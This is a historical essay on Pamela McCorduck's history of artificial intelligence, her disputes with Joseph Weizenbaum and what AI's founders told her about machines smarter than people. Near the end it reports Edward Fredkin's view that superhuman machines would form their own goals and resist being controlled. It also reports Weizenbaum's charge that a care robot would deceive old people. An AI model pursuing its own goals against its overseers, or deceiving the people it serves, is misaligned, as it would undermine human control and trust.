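# Pamela McCorduck's history of AI and its record of fears about thinking machines

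## Who was Pamela McCorduck, and how reliable is her record of AI's founders?

Pamela McCorduck (1940–2021) was an English-born American novelist and journalist who wrote the first modern history of artificial intelligence, *Machines Who Think* (1979). For the book, she taped interviews with most of the people who had started the field, which historians of science were then ignoring. Her book is therefore one of the few sources on what those people thought about the dangers of their own work, so its reliability matters.

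McCorduck came to AI by accident. In 1960 she was an English student at Berkeley, paying her way as a typist in the business school, when Edward Feigenbaum, a young assistant professor there, asked her to help with a book. She agreed before asking what it was about, according to her memoir, *This Could Be Important* (McCorduck, 2019). The book was *Computers and Thought* (1963), the first anthology of AI research, which Feigenbaum and his colleague Julian Feldman were assembling because their students had no textbook. McCorduck found the papers in small engineering libraries around the campus, then cut, pasted and typed. In 1965 she became Feigenbaum's assistant at Stanford. After a writing degree at Columbia and a year in Seattle, she moved to Pittsburgh in 1971, where her husband, Joseph Traub, took over the computer science department at Carnegie Mellon University and she taught English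 at the University of Pittsburgh. *The Artificial Intelligence Historian* (Lipton, 2021), published after her death, quotes Feigenbaum describing her as "dumped into this saturated milieu of the great and greatest in AI".

The field she entered was small. Feigenbaum's working definition of AI, which he gave her in 1960, was computers doing things that people would call intelligent if a human did them. By the early 1970s, such programs played chess and checkers, proved theorems, solved calculus problems and answered questions within tight limits, and one helped chemists. Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and MIT were the main centres.

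The name "artificial intelligence" was then less than twenty years old. In the summer of 1956 John McCarthy, a mathematician at Dartmouth College, and Marvin Minsky, then at Harvard, organised a conference at Dartmouth on machines that could think at a human level, with Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, as its senior figure. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon were invited as an afterthought, but they were the only ones to arrive with a working program. Their Logic Theorist proved theorems from Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*, using rules of thumb to pick out promising lines of proof instead of trying every one, and it later found a shorter proof of one theorem than the two philosophers had. McCorduck called Newell, Simon, Minsky and McCarthy the founding fathers of AI. The conference was somewhat disappointing. In a recollection she printed, McCarthy said that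 everyone there was "pretty stubborn about pursuing the ideas that he had before he came".

### How she made the book

In July 1973, on a summer visit to Stanford, McCorduck thought of writing a novel about the odd people she knew in AI. She then decided that a history would be easier, because she could interview a few of them and splice the tapes together. Feigenbaum arranged a lunch with McCarthy, who tried to talk her out of it. He said it was too soon because the major ideas had not yet emerged, and he suggested a mathematical topic that he thought would make a better book. In a 2019 interview for the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Pamela McCorduck*, she recalled that he had thought the history "a nutty idea". He nevertheless talked to her for nearly four hours and agreed to cooperate. Newell, Simon and their colleague Raj Reddy also agreed. By her account, they did so partly to keep her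 busy so that she would not coax Traub into leaving Pittsburgh.

Funding was harder to get. She needed money to travel and to pay someone to transcribe the tapes. The Office of Naval Research found the idea interesting and promised to think about it. The National Science Foundation objected that she was not a trained historian of science and, as she put it on the podcast, told her "you're only a writer". The National Endowment for the Humanities quickly turned her down, though it had a programme for work combining science and the humanities. Then an anonymous donor at MIT gave her a private grant. She learned only after the book came out that the donor was Edward Fredkin, a wealthy computer scientist whose foundation backed what he called crackpot ideas. She wrote that the book would not exist without him.

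SNAC's *McCorduck, Pamela, 1940-* (2016), an entry in an online directory of archives, says the National Endowment for the Humanities paid for the interviews. McCorduck credited Fredkin both in the memoir and on the podcast, and she is the better witness because she sought the money herself. But her two lists of the agencies that refused her also differ. On the podcast, she named the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and an Air Force office in place of the naval office and the humanities endowment. Her later recollections should be treated with some caution, since more than forty years had passed.

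The interviews themselves are more reliable evidence. SNAC's entry lists thirty-six people whom she recorded in 1974 and 1975. They include all four founders, along with Shannon, Feigenbaum, Fredkin, several researchers from Britain, and two of the field's fiercest critics, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum. Aupperlee (2021) recounted in *Pamela McCorduck's Contributions to the Birth of AI Continued Through Her Generosity* that McCorduck gave the transcripts and research papers to Carnegie Mellon's archives in 1978, a year before publication. The collection also holds cassettes of some of the interviews. She kept a journal throughout, and the handwritten notebooks are also at Carnegie Mellon.

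### The 1979 book, the 2004 edition and what came after

McCorduck's *Machines Who Think* has fourteen chapters in five parts. "Beginnings" covers the period from legendary automata to Alan Turing and the first attempts to compare brains with computers. In it, McCorduck argues that AI is the latest and most successful instance of a long Western tradition. Within that tradition she distinguishes a Hebraic view, which treats making artificial minds as forbidden, from a Hellenic view, which welcomes them. "The Turning Point" covers Dartmouth, the work of Newell, Simon and their programmer J. C. Shaw, and the game-playing programs. "Realizations" covers robots, language and vision, and has one chapter on practical uses.

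Parts III and V of the book cover fears of AI and objections to it. In "Us and Them", the first chapter of Part III, "Resistance", she speculated about why AI drives people to extremes. The next chapter, "L'Affaire Dreyfus", is about the philosopher Dreyfus, whom she presented as a committed mind that finds only what it expects to find. She acknowledged that scientists with the opposite commitment do the same. Part V, "The Tensions of Choice", begins with "Can a Made-Up Mind Be Moral?", where she asked whether AI can really be created and, if so, whether it should be, and reviewed Weizenbaum's case against parts of it. The last chapter, "Forging the Gods", is about the future. She said on the podcast that it was "very wishy washy, frankly", because in 1979 she did not know whether the field would succeed.

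For the second edition of *Machines Who Think* (2004), McCorduck left the original text unchanged and added a foreword, two timelines and a long afterword on the intervening twenty-five years. These additions took the book from 375 pages to nearly 600. A reviewer that summer, in *Pamela McCorduck and A.K. Peters (eds): Machines who think* (2004), thought it brave to reprint a technical book unchanged after so long, in a field with so many past hopes and disappointments. It was also the right decision for anyone using the book as evidence, because the main text still shows what she thought in 1979.

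Her other books mostly stay near the subject:

- *The Fifth Generation* (1983), with Feigenbaum, is about Japan's national AI project.
- *The Universal Machine* (1985) is a set of essays on computers and society, subtitled "Confessions of a Technological Optimist".
- *The Rise of the Expert Company* (1988), with Feigenbaum and Penny Nii, describes firms that used expert systems, programs that reason from rules and facts supplied by human specialists.
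- *Aaron's Code* (1990) is about the painter Harold Cohen and Aaron, the program Cohen wrote to make art.
- *The Futures of Women* (1996), with Nancy Ramsey, sketches alternative futures for women's work and standing.
- *The Edge of Chaos* (2007) and *Bounded Rationality* (2012) are novels, the successors to two she had published in the early 1970s.
- *This Could Be Important* (2019), the memoir, contains her answer to those who think AI could destroy humanity.

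### Mirowski's objections

The most serious criticism of *Machines Who Think* came from Philip Mirowski, an economist and historian at the University of Notre Dame, who reviewed the 1979 edition in the Winter 2003 issue of *AI Magazine*. He granted that no later popular history had done better and that most had borrowed her timeline and plot, but he objected to the plot, in which an age-old dream finally comes true.

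Mirowski argued that Simon's opinions run throughout the book. He found them in the central place it gives to symbol processing (the idea that thinking is the manipulation of symbols, in a brain or a computer), its disdainful portrayal of philosophers, its treatment of the mathematician John von Neumann's doubts about thinking machines as perverse, and its choice of Dartmouth as the pivotal event. McCorduck had admitted that her account was personal and impressionistic, but Mirowski wrote that she had not told her readers how far her friendships at Carnegie Mellon had influenced it.

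Mirowski also thought she had left out where AI came from. Operations research grew up in the Second World War as a way of advising commanders, and later managers, by mathematical analysis. By the mid-1950s it was in danger of becoming a routine specialist service like accountancy. On Mirowski's account, Newell and Simon wanted to extend it to the ill-defined decisions that generals and chief executives make, and AI was the result. This would explain why so much early AI was done in business schools and why the field depended so heavily on military money, above all from DARPA between 1962 and 1975. McCorduck's own memoir supports the point about business schools, since Feigenbaum and Feldman had both taken their doctorates in Carnegie's school of industrial administration. Mirowski's account also puts the RAND Corporation, the defence think tank in Santa Monica whose computer ran the Logic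 Theorist, near the centre of the story. He was even willing to move the field's starting point from Dartmouth to a 1950 RAND team called Applied Robotology.

By his count, *Machines Who Think* mentions operations research twice, both times in passing. McCorduck had said that AI "did not originate in the search for solutions to practical problems", but she almost certainly knew of the military's interest, since she had asked the Office of Naval Research, among others, for money.

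His best evidence came from her own files. Shaw, who wrote the Logic Theorist's code and shared the credit for it with Newell and Simon, told her on June 16, 1975 that he had seen AI "not as the threat continually written about in science fiction" but as a way past the limits of operations research. McCorduck did not take up the remark. This is awkward for her, but she does not seem to have been trying to protect the field, since a pioneer dismissing the science-fiction threat would have suited an optimistic book. The remark did not fit her story about ancient dreams and ancient dread, which seems to be why she passed over it.

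Mirowski had just published *Machine Dreams* (2002), which gives operations research a large role, and he used his review partly to promote that view. His two main charges, that Simon's voice governed McCorduck's book and that the book leaves out operations research, are also hard to reconcile. Simon often stressed AI's connection to operations research and wrote in 1987 that AI's history goes back almost to the beginnings of that field, so a book governed by his voice ought to have included it. McCorduck, an English teacher, more likely left it out because she found Homer and *Frankenstein* more interesting than logistics.

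Still, later historians have mostly agreed with Mirowski. Staley's *Histories of artificial intelligence* calls the Dartmouth story a conventional origin myth. Penn's *Animo nullius* traces how the early American theorists profited from corporate and military investment after the war. Garvey's *Broken Promises* (2018) complains that insiders and developers have written most of AI's history, usually from a narrowly American point of view, and its footnote lists McCorduck first.

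### Using her as a witness

McCorduck later conceded much of this. In the memoir she called the story of four American founders "possibly skewed" and said somebody should write a seriously revised history correcting her own. She named Margaret Masterman, who set up a language research unit in Cambridge, England, in 1955 and did pioneering work on machine translation. Masterman is not among the thirty-six interviewees, all of whom were men.

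She was open, too, about the friendships. Simon stopped at her house for a sherry almost every week on his walk home, and he, Newell and their wives belonged to a monthly discussion group that she organised. She wrote that she could not judge the scientific importance of the work, so she gave these exciting people "the benefit of the doubt". A scene from 1983 that McCorduck told in *This Could Be Important* shows how thoroughly she had absorbed Simon's thinking. At the opening of a building at Columbia, the provost gave a speech that she had drafted. Simon, sitting next to her, whispered to ask whether she knew whose ideas those were. She answered that they were his, recycled, and he corrected her, saying that they were also Newell's and their colleague Alan Perlis's.

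The founders disagreed about how good the histories were. The publisher of the 2004 edition quotes Simon calling McCorduck's book "the most reliable source on the first couple of decades". The quotation is dated March 2004, three years after Simon died, so at least the date is wrong. At an anniversary of his Stanford laboratory, McCarthy was asked why computer scientists did not write their own histories, and he remarked that the existing ones weren't very good. McCorduck hoped he meant only that hers was out of date.

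Fredkin's funding of the book is less worrying than it looks. No newspaper would let an interviewee pay for a story, but McCorduck did not know he was the donor, so she could not have flattered him on purpose. She did know that the donor was at MIT, one of the three places she was writing about, and this may have made her slightly kinder to it, though drinking sherry with Simon probably influenced her more.

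Even so, McCorduck interviewed AI's four founders when nobody else did, and all four are now dead. A historian of science, a little embarrassed, later told her that the profession had stayed away at first because "we weren't sure it would turn out to be important." She also deposited the interview transcripts, so readers who distrust the book can consult them, as Mirowski did when he quoted Shaw.

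Some parts of her record are more reliable than others. A taped answer from 1975 is good evidence of what a man was willing to tell a friendly interviewer. Her journal entries date from the time, but they are her paraphrase. Secondhand stories are weaker still, even the famous ones. The best-known line in the book is Simon's announcement to a class in January 1956 that he and Newell had invented a thinking machine over Christmas. It comes from Feigenbaum, who was a student in the room, speaking almost twenty years later. When McCorduck repeated it to Simon, he laughed in disbelief and asked, "Did I say that?" Later histories that repeat the story add little support, since so many of them took it from her.

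Her sympathies affect the reliability of her record of fear more than her memory does. She shared the founders' optimism, and by her own account the only adversaries she recognised in the 1970s were people who said that AI could never work. Her book reflects this by treating alarm as something outsiders feel and giving it its own section under "Resistance". So when a founder sounds untroubled in her pages, that may partly reflect her own optimism, and where she reports no worry at all, she may never have asked. She had no motive to invent a founder's worries and some motive to leave them out, so the worries that founders do voice to her deserve more weight than the reassurances around them.

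## Why did she think people fear thinking machines, and where did Joseph Weizenbaum disagree?

McCorduck looked for the fear of AI in old stories because she thought AI itself came from them. In *Machines Who Think* she wrote that the field began with "an ancient wish to forge the gods". For most of history people could satisfy the wish only in fiction, or with clockwork and trickery. The computer gave them something that might work, and in her account they still had their old mixed feelings about artificial minds.

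McCorduck called the delighted, welcoming attitude toward thinking machines Hellenic. In the *Iliad*, Hephaestus, the lame god of metalworking, leans on golden women whom Homer gives minds and voices, and his wheeled tripods roll themselves to the gods' gatherings. None of the other gods object. She contrasted this with the Hebraic view, expressed in the Second Commandment, which forbids graven images and likenesses of anything in heaven, on earth or in the water. In a passage that the website Brewminate reprints, she took this to mean that people who dabble in such things "violate the territory of gods". She also noticed that the instructions for building the Ark of the Covenant, which follow soon after, break the rule.

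McCorduck took the two names from Matthew Arnold's *Culture and Anarchy* (1869), which she read in her first year at college. She admitted in her memoir that for years she forgot she had borrowed them. She also changed what they meant. Arnold used Hebraism for strictness of conscience and Hellenism for seeing things as they really are, and he thought a society needed both. McCorduck reduced the Hebraic side to fear and a sense of sacrilege.

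She traced that fear through the golem of Prague, a clay servant whom a rabbi brings to life, and Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920). The play introduced the word "robot", and its robots kill nearly everyone. She gave the most weight to Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), which she thought contained nearly all the psychological, moral and social elements of AI's history.

Her argument about the present is roughly that Western people inherit a feeling that nobody may make a mind, whether or not they still hold the religion behind it. AI researchers propose to make one, which sets off the old dread. But a taboo is not evidence that the forbidden thing does harm, so anyone who wants to know what AI might do has to put the dread aside and look at the actual risks. McCorduck thought there would still be things to worry about. She wrote in the memoir that no significant technology comes "unambivalently",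 and that she had arrived at her own optimism "along with some grave misgivings".

She also had a second explanation, wounded pride, which she did not always keep separate from the first. She called it the Wicked Queen syndrome, after the queen in *Snow White*, except that the mirror must now say who is the smartest of them all. On a panel at Berkeley in 1976, she compared a philosopher who says that machines can never think to the nineteenth-century doctors and philosophers who had said the same of women. Pride and taboo are different, however. Someone can hate the idea of a machine outranking him without thinking it a sin to build one, and he would presumably dislike intelligent Martians just as much.

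Her evidence that living critics felt a taboo is thin. The physicist Arno Penzias once woke her with a half-hour telephone lecture on why machines would never think, and she wondered whether his religious beliefs were behind it. At an Oxford meeting in 1999, the mathematician Richard Brent suspected the same of Roger Penrose, another physicist who had written against AI, but she noted in her journal that "this we don't know". Some of her colleagues in the Pittsburgh English department complained that her book showed she had "sold out to the machines", which sounds more like a charge of disloyalty than of blasphemy. In the religious magazine Christianity Today, *If a machine learns to think, what will it have in mind?* (1984) called her "head cheerleader" and complained that she was "deliriously happy" to see the usual definition of man become obsolete, which is closer to a charge of pride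 than of making graven images.

### Stories that fit neither attitude

The stories do not divide neatly. The tradition that forbade images also produced the golem, whose maker is a pious man using holy names to protect his people. In McCorduck's summary, the golem spies on the gentiles of Prague, which is useful work, yet he also appears on her list of creations gone rogue. In one well-known version, he runs wild because the rabbi makes an operating error, forgetting to deactivate him before the Sabbath.

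The Greek stories are less cheerful than the word "Hellenic" suggests. The Washington Examiner's *Acts of Creation*, a review of the classicist Adrienne Mayor's work on ancient robots, lists the "sinister" Pandora alongside Hephaestus's helpers. According to the poet Hesiod, Hephaestus made her too, on Zeus's orders, as a punishment for mankind. The Economist's *Mechanical beasts and where to find them* suggests reading the story of Talos, the bronze giant who guarded Crete, as a warning against giving machines the power to kill when they cannot make moral judgments. A reader can share that worry without believing that the gods had forbidden such machines.

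*Frankenstein* is the most awkward case because McCorduck put so much weight on it. Shelley subtitled it *The Modern Prometheus*, after a figure from Greek myth. Victor Frankenstein does come to feel that his work was unholy, but his creature starts out gentle and turns violent only after Victor abandons him and everyone else who sees him drives him away. The novel can be read as a story about neglecting what one has made. Victor later destroys the half-finished mate he promised the creature because the pair might breed and endanger the human race. He may be wrong about the danger, but he is reasoning about consequences, as McCorduck wanted AI's critics to do.

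So the Hebraic and Hellenic views look less like two traditions than like two moods, which can turn up in the same story or the same person. This weakens her argument somewhat. It depends on separating dread from warning, and in the best-known stories they come mixed. (McCarthy had a plainer explanation for all the fictional monsters, which was that stories need villains.)

### Weizenbaum, ELIZA and the visitor at Stanford

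The taboo explanation fits Joseph Weizenbaum badly, since he had made a talking machine himself. Born in Berlin in 1923, he left Germany in January 1936, and at MIT in the mid-1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations. Its best-known script, Doctor, imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's phrases into questions without understanding them. According to The New Republic's *Does It Hold Up?*, he expected the program to dazzle people without fooling them, and had not anticipated how much some of them wanted to be fooled. Some of his colleagues foresaw an age of cheap automated therapy.

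McCorduck watched such a conversation at Stanford in 1965. The visiting Soviet computer scientist Andrei Yershov wanted to see Doctor, which ran at the Stanford AI laboratory a few miles away. Graduate students had connected it to a teletype on campus. McCorduck attributed the program to Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist who wanted to use it in mental hospitals, but Doctor was the name of Weizenbaum's script, and Colby developed his own version. Yershov, jet-lagged, typed that he had been travelling a lot. When the program asked about his family, he began to confide his worries about his wife and children and his distance from them, while McCorduck and the students stood behind him and tried not to stare.

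The man using ELIZA knew that no human being was at the other end. This unsettled Weizenbaum, who called the effect an illusion of understanding. McCorduck saw "a connection between two minds." She found it uncanny but "never thought it was wicked," and she kept thinking about it for the rest of her life.

Weizenbaum set out his objection in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He thought the limits on computers' use should depend on what people ought to do with them, not on what computers could do, which was the subject of most arguments about AI at the time. His main examples were judges and psychiatrists. A computer might well decide cases or make psychiatric judgments, and might sometimes decide correctly, but he thought its grounds would be ones no human being should accept, because it had never lived a human life. This objection would still apply if machines improved. The New Republic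 quotes a more cautious version, in which people should not "now" give computers "tasks that demand wisdom" because nobody knows how to make them wise.

Weizenbaum named two kinds of project that computer scientists should refuse. The first kind, which he called obscene, included replacing a person with a computer in work that calls for respect, understanding or love. He said that civilised people should feel disgust at the thought. The second kind had irreversible side effects that nobody could fully foresee. One example was automatic speech recognition, which he feared would make eavesdropping cheap.

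AI researchers took the book seriously enough to be angry about it. By March 1976 McCarthy was collecting comments on it in files on the Stanford laboratory's computer. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg (1976) sent him a review he had just submitted to *The New York Times*.

### How McCorduck treated him

McCorduck's best reply to Weizenbaum, in the chapter "Can a Made-Up Mind Be Moral?" of *Machines Who Think*, was about judges. Human judges have not always been kind to women and minorities, and speaking for them, she wrote, "I'd rather take my chances with an impartial computer." Her reply addresses Weizenbaum's own question of who should decide and why, but it depends on the computer being impartial, which someone would have to check.

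McCorduck's worst reply to Weizenbaum was to suggest in the book that his rise as the field's moral critic might have something to do with his decline as a scientist. Her evidence was a confidential source, who told her Weizenbaum had said he would give his right arm to have done a certain piece of AI work. On November 9, 1979, soon after publication, Weizenbaum telephoned from West Berlin and complained for forty minutes. He said she had posed as neutral while thanking Newell, Simon and Minsky for reading the manuscript. She replied that they had read it only for technical content. When he asked who had told her the story about the right arm, she would not say. She asked whether it was untrue, and he did not answer. The story hardly matters to his argument about judges, which could be right even if he was envious.

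The memoir chapter "Dissenters", written about forty years later, is harsher. McCorduck called Weizenbaum's book "poorly argued, impressionistic" and full of exaggeration. Offended by its portrait of AI researchers as narrow people, she listed their spare-time interests: Simon's languages and painting, Minsky's music, Feigenbaum's sailing and choral singing. The list is a fair reply to the insult, but cultivated people can still build things they shouldn't. To his warning that AI could bring about another Holocaust, she replied that the most repressive states of the time, China and the Soviet Union, ran on ballpoint pens and guns. She conceded that he had been prophetic about companies and governments using AI to track people, but blamed this on human failure, "enabled by, but not the fault of, AI".

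As McCorduck told it, she and Weizenbaum ended the 1979 call by agreeing that they saw the world differently. She thought life was slowly getting better, and he thought it was getting worse. Six years later she put her optimism in the subtitle of *The Universal Machine*, and in the memoir she explained what she meant by technological optimism. The agricultural, industrial and scientific revolutions all had drawbacks, she wrote, but nearly everyone agreed that the benefits outweighed them, and she believed the same about computers and AI.

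### The geriatric robot

Their quarrel became public with *The Fifth Generation* (1983). In the spring of 1982 Feigenbaum told McCorduck that Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry was backing an ambitious project to build a new kind of computer for AI. The machines would store large amounts of knowledge and draw inferences from it very fast by carrying out many steps at once. The design suited Feigenbaum's view that intelligent behaviour depends on deep, specific knowledge, not just reasoning power. He and McCorduck toured the participating companies that summer. At Hitachi they heard that the ministry had "made them do it", while NEC was determined to make the project succeed.

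McCorduck recalled that the whole thing seemed "terribly fragile" to her. The book she wrote with Feigenbaum was much more alarming. They called for an American project on the scale of the Moon landing, and warned that without one the country faced "the end, the wimpish end, of the American century". McCarthy's draft review for the magazine *Reason*, *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983), was calmer, and described the Japanese project as one attempt to break the country's habit of copying. In old age, McCorduck again argued from national rivalry, with China in Japan's place.

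A short passage about caring for the old caused the trouble. In it, a geriatric robot bathes you, feeds you and wheels you out into the sun. It is not after your money. Best of all, it listens, asks to hear again how wonderful or dreadful your children are, and "means it". People ought to be doing all this, according to the passage, but they "grow bored, get greedy, want variety".

The New York Review of Books printed a long and hostile review by Weizenbaum on October 27, 1983. He and the book's two authors all confirmed that he wrote it in letters to the magazine that December. He opened with a passage from the book about intellectuals who ignore the computer and end up in "a quaint museum of the intellect". He replaced the computer with a blank and observed that, with "national socialism" filled in, Goebbels could have said it at the Berlin book burning of 1933. He also mentioned Marx,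 Pinochet and Stalin. McCorduck remembered the villains as Mussolini, Hitler and Pinochet. Only Pinochet is correct, so her account of his argument needs similar care. In her memoir, he "thundered" that only people must look after people, and the robot shocked him most.

Weizenbaum's review contains no such rule. He complained that the robot was "programmed to lie" to old people about understanding their stories and enjoying them. He asked why so many patients preferred machines to doctors, and suggested finding out what was wrong with the doctors before bringing in a computer. He also wrote at length about weapons. The authors had promised "other compelling reasons" for an American project besides defence, but he found none in the next forty pages. He thought students in AI laboratories should know that their work would probably end up with the military.

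In their December exchange with Weizenbaum, Feigenbaum and McCorduck called the robot "an obvious sendup". They announced that work on it had "tottered to a halt" so that they could build him an expert system for recognising jokes. Weizenbaum answered that calling the robot a joke "doesn't help". He wrote that somebody could and would build such a machine, and that it fitted naturally into the world the rest of the book described.

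In her memoir, McCorduck explained that she had put the robot in as light relief because the book was getting too technical. She had tried it out on the novelist Hortense Calisher, who was in her seventies and thought it hilarious. Feigenbaum had doubts and the editor cut it, but McCorduck put it back. There is no reason to doubt that she meant it as a joke, but about twenty years later Sebastian Thrun, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon who wanted his grandmother to be able to stay in her own home, developed Nursebot Pearl, a wheeled robot that reminded old people to take their medicine. By the time McCorduck wrote the memoir, she was in her seventies herself and had watched friends pay for home helpers who would not get off their phones. She wanted a geriatric robot of her own, writing, "Sign me up." Weizenbaum had correctly predicted that people would build one, and she now thought they should.

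He was also mostly right about Japan. He had predicted some remarkable hardware, nothing radically ahead of American designs, and very little chance of full success. The project's ten-year programme ended in 1992. It drew good young researchers into the field, and at their peak its specialised machines reached their performance goals. But its leaders dropped their plans for computers that would understand ordinary language, the useful applications never appeared, and the project did little for AI itself. Meanwhile, cheap standard components were making special-purpose machines obsolete. This assessment comes from a 1993 evaluation by Feigenbaum and Howard Shrobe of MIT, which McCorduck reported frankly. Weizenbaum's wider claim, that it was absurd to expect machines to handle the whole range of problems that people can, has held up much less well.

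### Does the taboo explanation answer him?

McCorduck's theory is about why people recoil from making artificial minds, so it does not address Weizenbaum's objection, which was to giving machines particular jobs, whatever went on inside them. Even if some inherited dread did move him, that would not show he was wrong. Likewise, an ancient wish to forge the gods is no better a reason to build AI than an ancient taboo is to stop. Weizenbaum's question was Hebraic in Arnold's original sense because it was about conscience, which McCorduck had left out when she used the term.

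Her suspicion does apply to one part of his book, where he called some projects obscene and said that civilised people should feel disgust at them. There he was asking readers to trust the kind of reaction she had warned about, and he offered little further argument to those who felt no disgust.

Her better replies compared the machine with what people actually get, rather than appealing to taboo. People may face a prejudiced judge, or see a psychiatrist once a month at best. She also suspected that when Weizenbaum wanted a human being to look after the old, the work would fall to a woman. Comparing machines with the care people actually get is a strong argument against him, because he tended to compare them with human care at its best. He suggested finding out why doctors and teachers fail and correcting it, which is sensible but too slow to help current patients.

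McCorduck left the charge of lying unanswered. The 1983 letter contained jokes but no answer to it, and in the memoir she defended robot carers because they were needed and they worked. Yershov knew he was talking to a machine, but many of the people most likely to get a geriatric robot would not. *The Limits of Computation*, a scholarly article on ELIZA, suggests that the ability to create personas was probably what led OpenAI to give ChatGPT its conversational form in 2022. McCorduck told a story about a patient with Alzheimer's disease whose robot began to sing like Frank Sinatra. "That isn't Frankie!" the woman said crossly. McCorduck offered this as an example of how a nearly right imitation can disturb people, but it also shows a confused old woman correctly objecting to being deceived.

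## What did the founders tell her about machines smarter than people?

According to McCorduck, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon each conceded that machines would eventually out-think people, although they wrote their first program to imitate how people prove theorems rather than to outperform people. Most of what she reported the founders saying about this is in her memoir, partly in journal entries from the 1970s and partly from memory.

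### Simon's beasties

The boldest remark came from Simon, and McCorduck recorded it in her journal for November 3, 1974. He told her she was not a real humanist, because she was willing to admit that something other than a person could pass on human values. He then proposed a referendum. If computers, which he called "beasties", shared human values, were less prone to human frailty and could carry those values on better than flesh and blood, should people vote to let the beasties replace them? McCorduck "didn't reject it out of hand, which astonished him". In the same entry, she noted how far she had come since taking offence at the idea of computers writing novels.

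Simon had asked other people the same question, and it once nearly got him thrown out of a dinner party at Yale. It is hard to tell whether he wanted the beasties to win the vote or just enjoyed the reaction. He stipulated that the beasties share human values, and so skipped what many people now consider the hardest part. McCorduck came to see this, writing in 2019 that human values are elastic and that the beasties might have values of their own. She added that Simon, who had died eighteen years earlier, would have agreed, but that was her guess.

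### Newell's two stories

Newell was blunter. McCorduck remembered him, in the mid-1970s, repeating the common reassurance that machines and people would each do what they did best. "But that's bullshit," he said. The machines would keep getting smarter, he added, and "there won't be much left for humans to do." She gave no journal date for this, but the remark may well have stuck in her mind because Newell rarely swore.

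Newell gave his address "Fairy Tales" in September 1976 at a Carnegie Mellon dinner in honour of his new professorship. It later appeared in print, so the record of it does not depend on McCorduck's memory. Newell called computing "the technology of enchantment". He said that it applies knowledge to action to reach goals, and that its parts were getting smaller, faster and more reliable at the same time, so people could put intelligent behaviour into every part of the world. "With it, we could build an enchanted land," he said. But heroes in fairy tales must first undergo trials and overcome dangers, and Newell said that people would likewise have to grow in wisdom and maturity. McCorduck, who was in the audience, loved the speech. For years afterwards, whenever computing caused serious trouble, she reminded herself that "we must earn our prize".

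This was a mild warning, since the heroes of fairy tales usually succeed. Another of Newell's favourite stories leaves its hero's fate open. On a flight from Boston to San Francisco in the summer of 1977, he retold Frank Stockton's "The Lady, or the Tiger?" to McCorduck. A young man in an arena must open one of two doors, with a woman he will marry behind one and a tiger behind the other. The princess who loves him knows which is which, but is jealous of the woman. She signals a door, and the story ends there. Newell thought it showed that nobody can accurately predict the outcome of a complex process, even when every step is determined. A computer does only what people tell it to do, but they cannot know exactly what that will be. He used the story again in 1980, in his presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence.

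### McCarthy's literary problem

John McCarthy was the most consistently cheerful of the four. After their long lunch in July 1973, McCorduck wrote in her journal that he brought "a wonderful intelligent optimism to life". If anyone mentioned a problem with technology, he would reply that there was a technological solution.

He attributed all the murderous robots in fiction to what he called the literary problem. "You can't make stories out of things working well," he told McCorduck more than once. A story needs conflict, with an "us" to identify with and a "them" to root against, and in stories about technology the machine is the "them". McCorduck thought he might have given her the fullest version at a lunch in New York in September 2002, the last time she saw him. He added that real technology was mixed but on the whole "a tremendous benefit to the human race", and that he saw no reason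 why AI should be different. She said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that she had found the literary problem convincing.

McCarthy liked to answer gloomy stories with arithmetic. In his Magic Doctor puzzle, which McCorduck had printed in *The Universal Machine*, a young doctor discovers that he can cure anyone by touch. McCarthy suggested that a writer might have the doctor collapse from exhaustion, get locked away by a threatened medical establishment, or be murdered by a religious fanatic who believes in suffering. McCarthy then calculated that the doctor could heal all the sick people on earth by working a few hours a day.

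A simpler version of the calculation, which counts only people who would otherwise die, shows how this could be. About 50 million people died each year in the mid-1980s, or roughly 140,000 a day. If helpers moved that many people past the doctor at ten a second, he could touch them all in about four hours.

The puzzle usefully counters the storyteller's instinct that every gift must have terrible consequences. But it assumes that the healing touch works, and people who worry about superhuman machines mostly doubt the equivalent assumption, that the machine will do what its makers want. The literary problem has a similar gap, because novelists would need villains whether AI was dangerous or harmless, so their robots are not evidence either way. McCarthy's point about the record of technology is stronger, though no earlier technology was cleverer than the people using it.

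### Minsky's hope and Fredkin's pets

McCorduck's last recorded conversation with Marvin Minsky was at his house in Brookline in the fall of 2013. She asked him where he would like AI to go. He thought for a while and said, "I'd like to see it step in where humans fail." He was describing a wish, and she did not ask what he expected to happen. He had been much less reassuring in print.

The most unsettling predictions in her work come from Edward Fredkin, who was her secret funder rather than a founder. In the memoir, she recalled him saying more than forty years earlier that mature AIs would find people dull and might keep them as pets. In *Machines Who Think*, written much closer to the interviews, he explains why. He imagined two AIs, Sam and George, side by side so that they could exchange information very quickly. If you knocked on Sam and asked what they were talking about, then before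 you finished the word "about", Sam would probably have said more to George than all the people who ever lived have said. The only useful answer he could give you would be "Things in general."

Fredkin also told her that machines would develop their own goals whatever anybody did. He said people might postpone this or even avoid it, but he thought it would be very hard to keep a machine "a million times smarter than you" as a slave. This is a clear statement, in 1979, of the problem of controlling superhuman machines.

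McCorduck put little emphasis on the danger of machines smarter than people. The contents page of her 1979 book includes her summary of the last chapter, "Forging the Gods", which describes AI as a key to understanding the mind, comparable to the theory of evolution in biology, and as a bridge between science and art. It does not mention danger.

### Were the founders really unafraid?

In her memoir, McCorduck asked why none of the four founders had shared the "fevered fears" of later figures such as the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, who had both warned in 2014 that AI might threaten humanity's existence. She gave two reasons. First, success had seemed very far off, so it was better to leave the problems to the people who would face them than to make hypothetical rules. Second, the founders were realists who knew that technology had done more good than harm.

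Newell died in 1992, Simon in 2001 and McCarthy in 2011, so they never heard those warnings. Minsky lived until January 2016, but McCorduck talked with him in Brookline a year too early to ask about them. Her claim therefore has to rest on what the four men said before the argument became famous.

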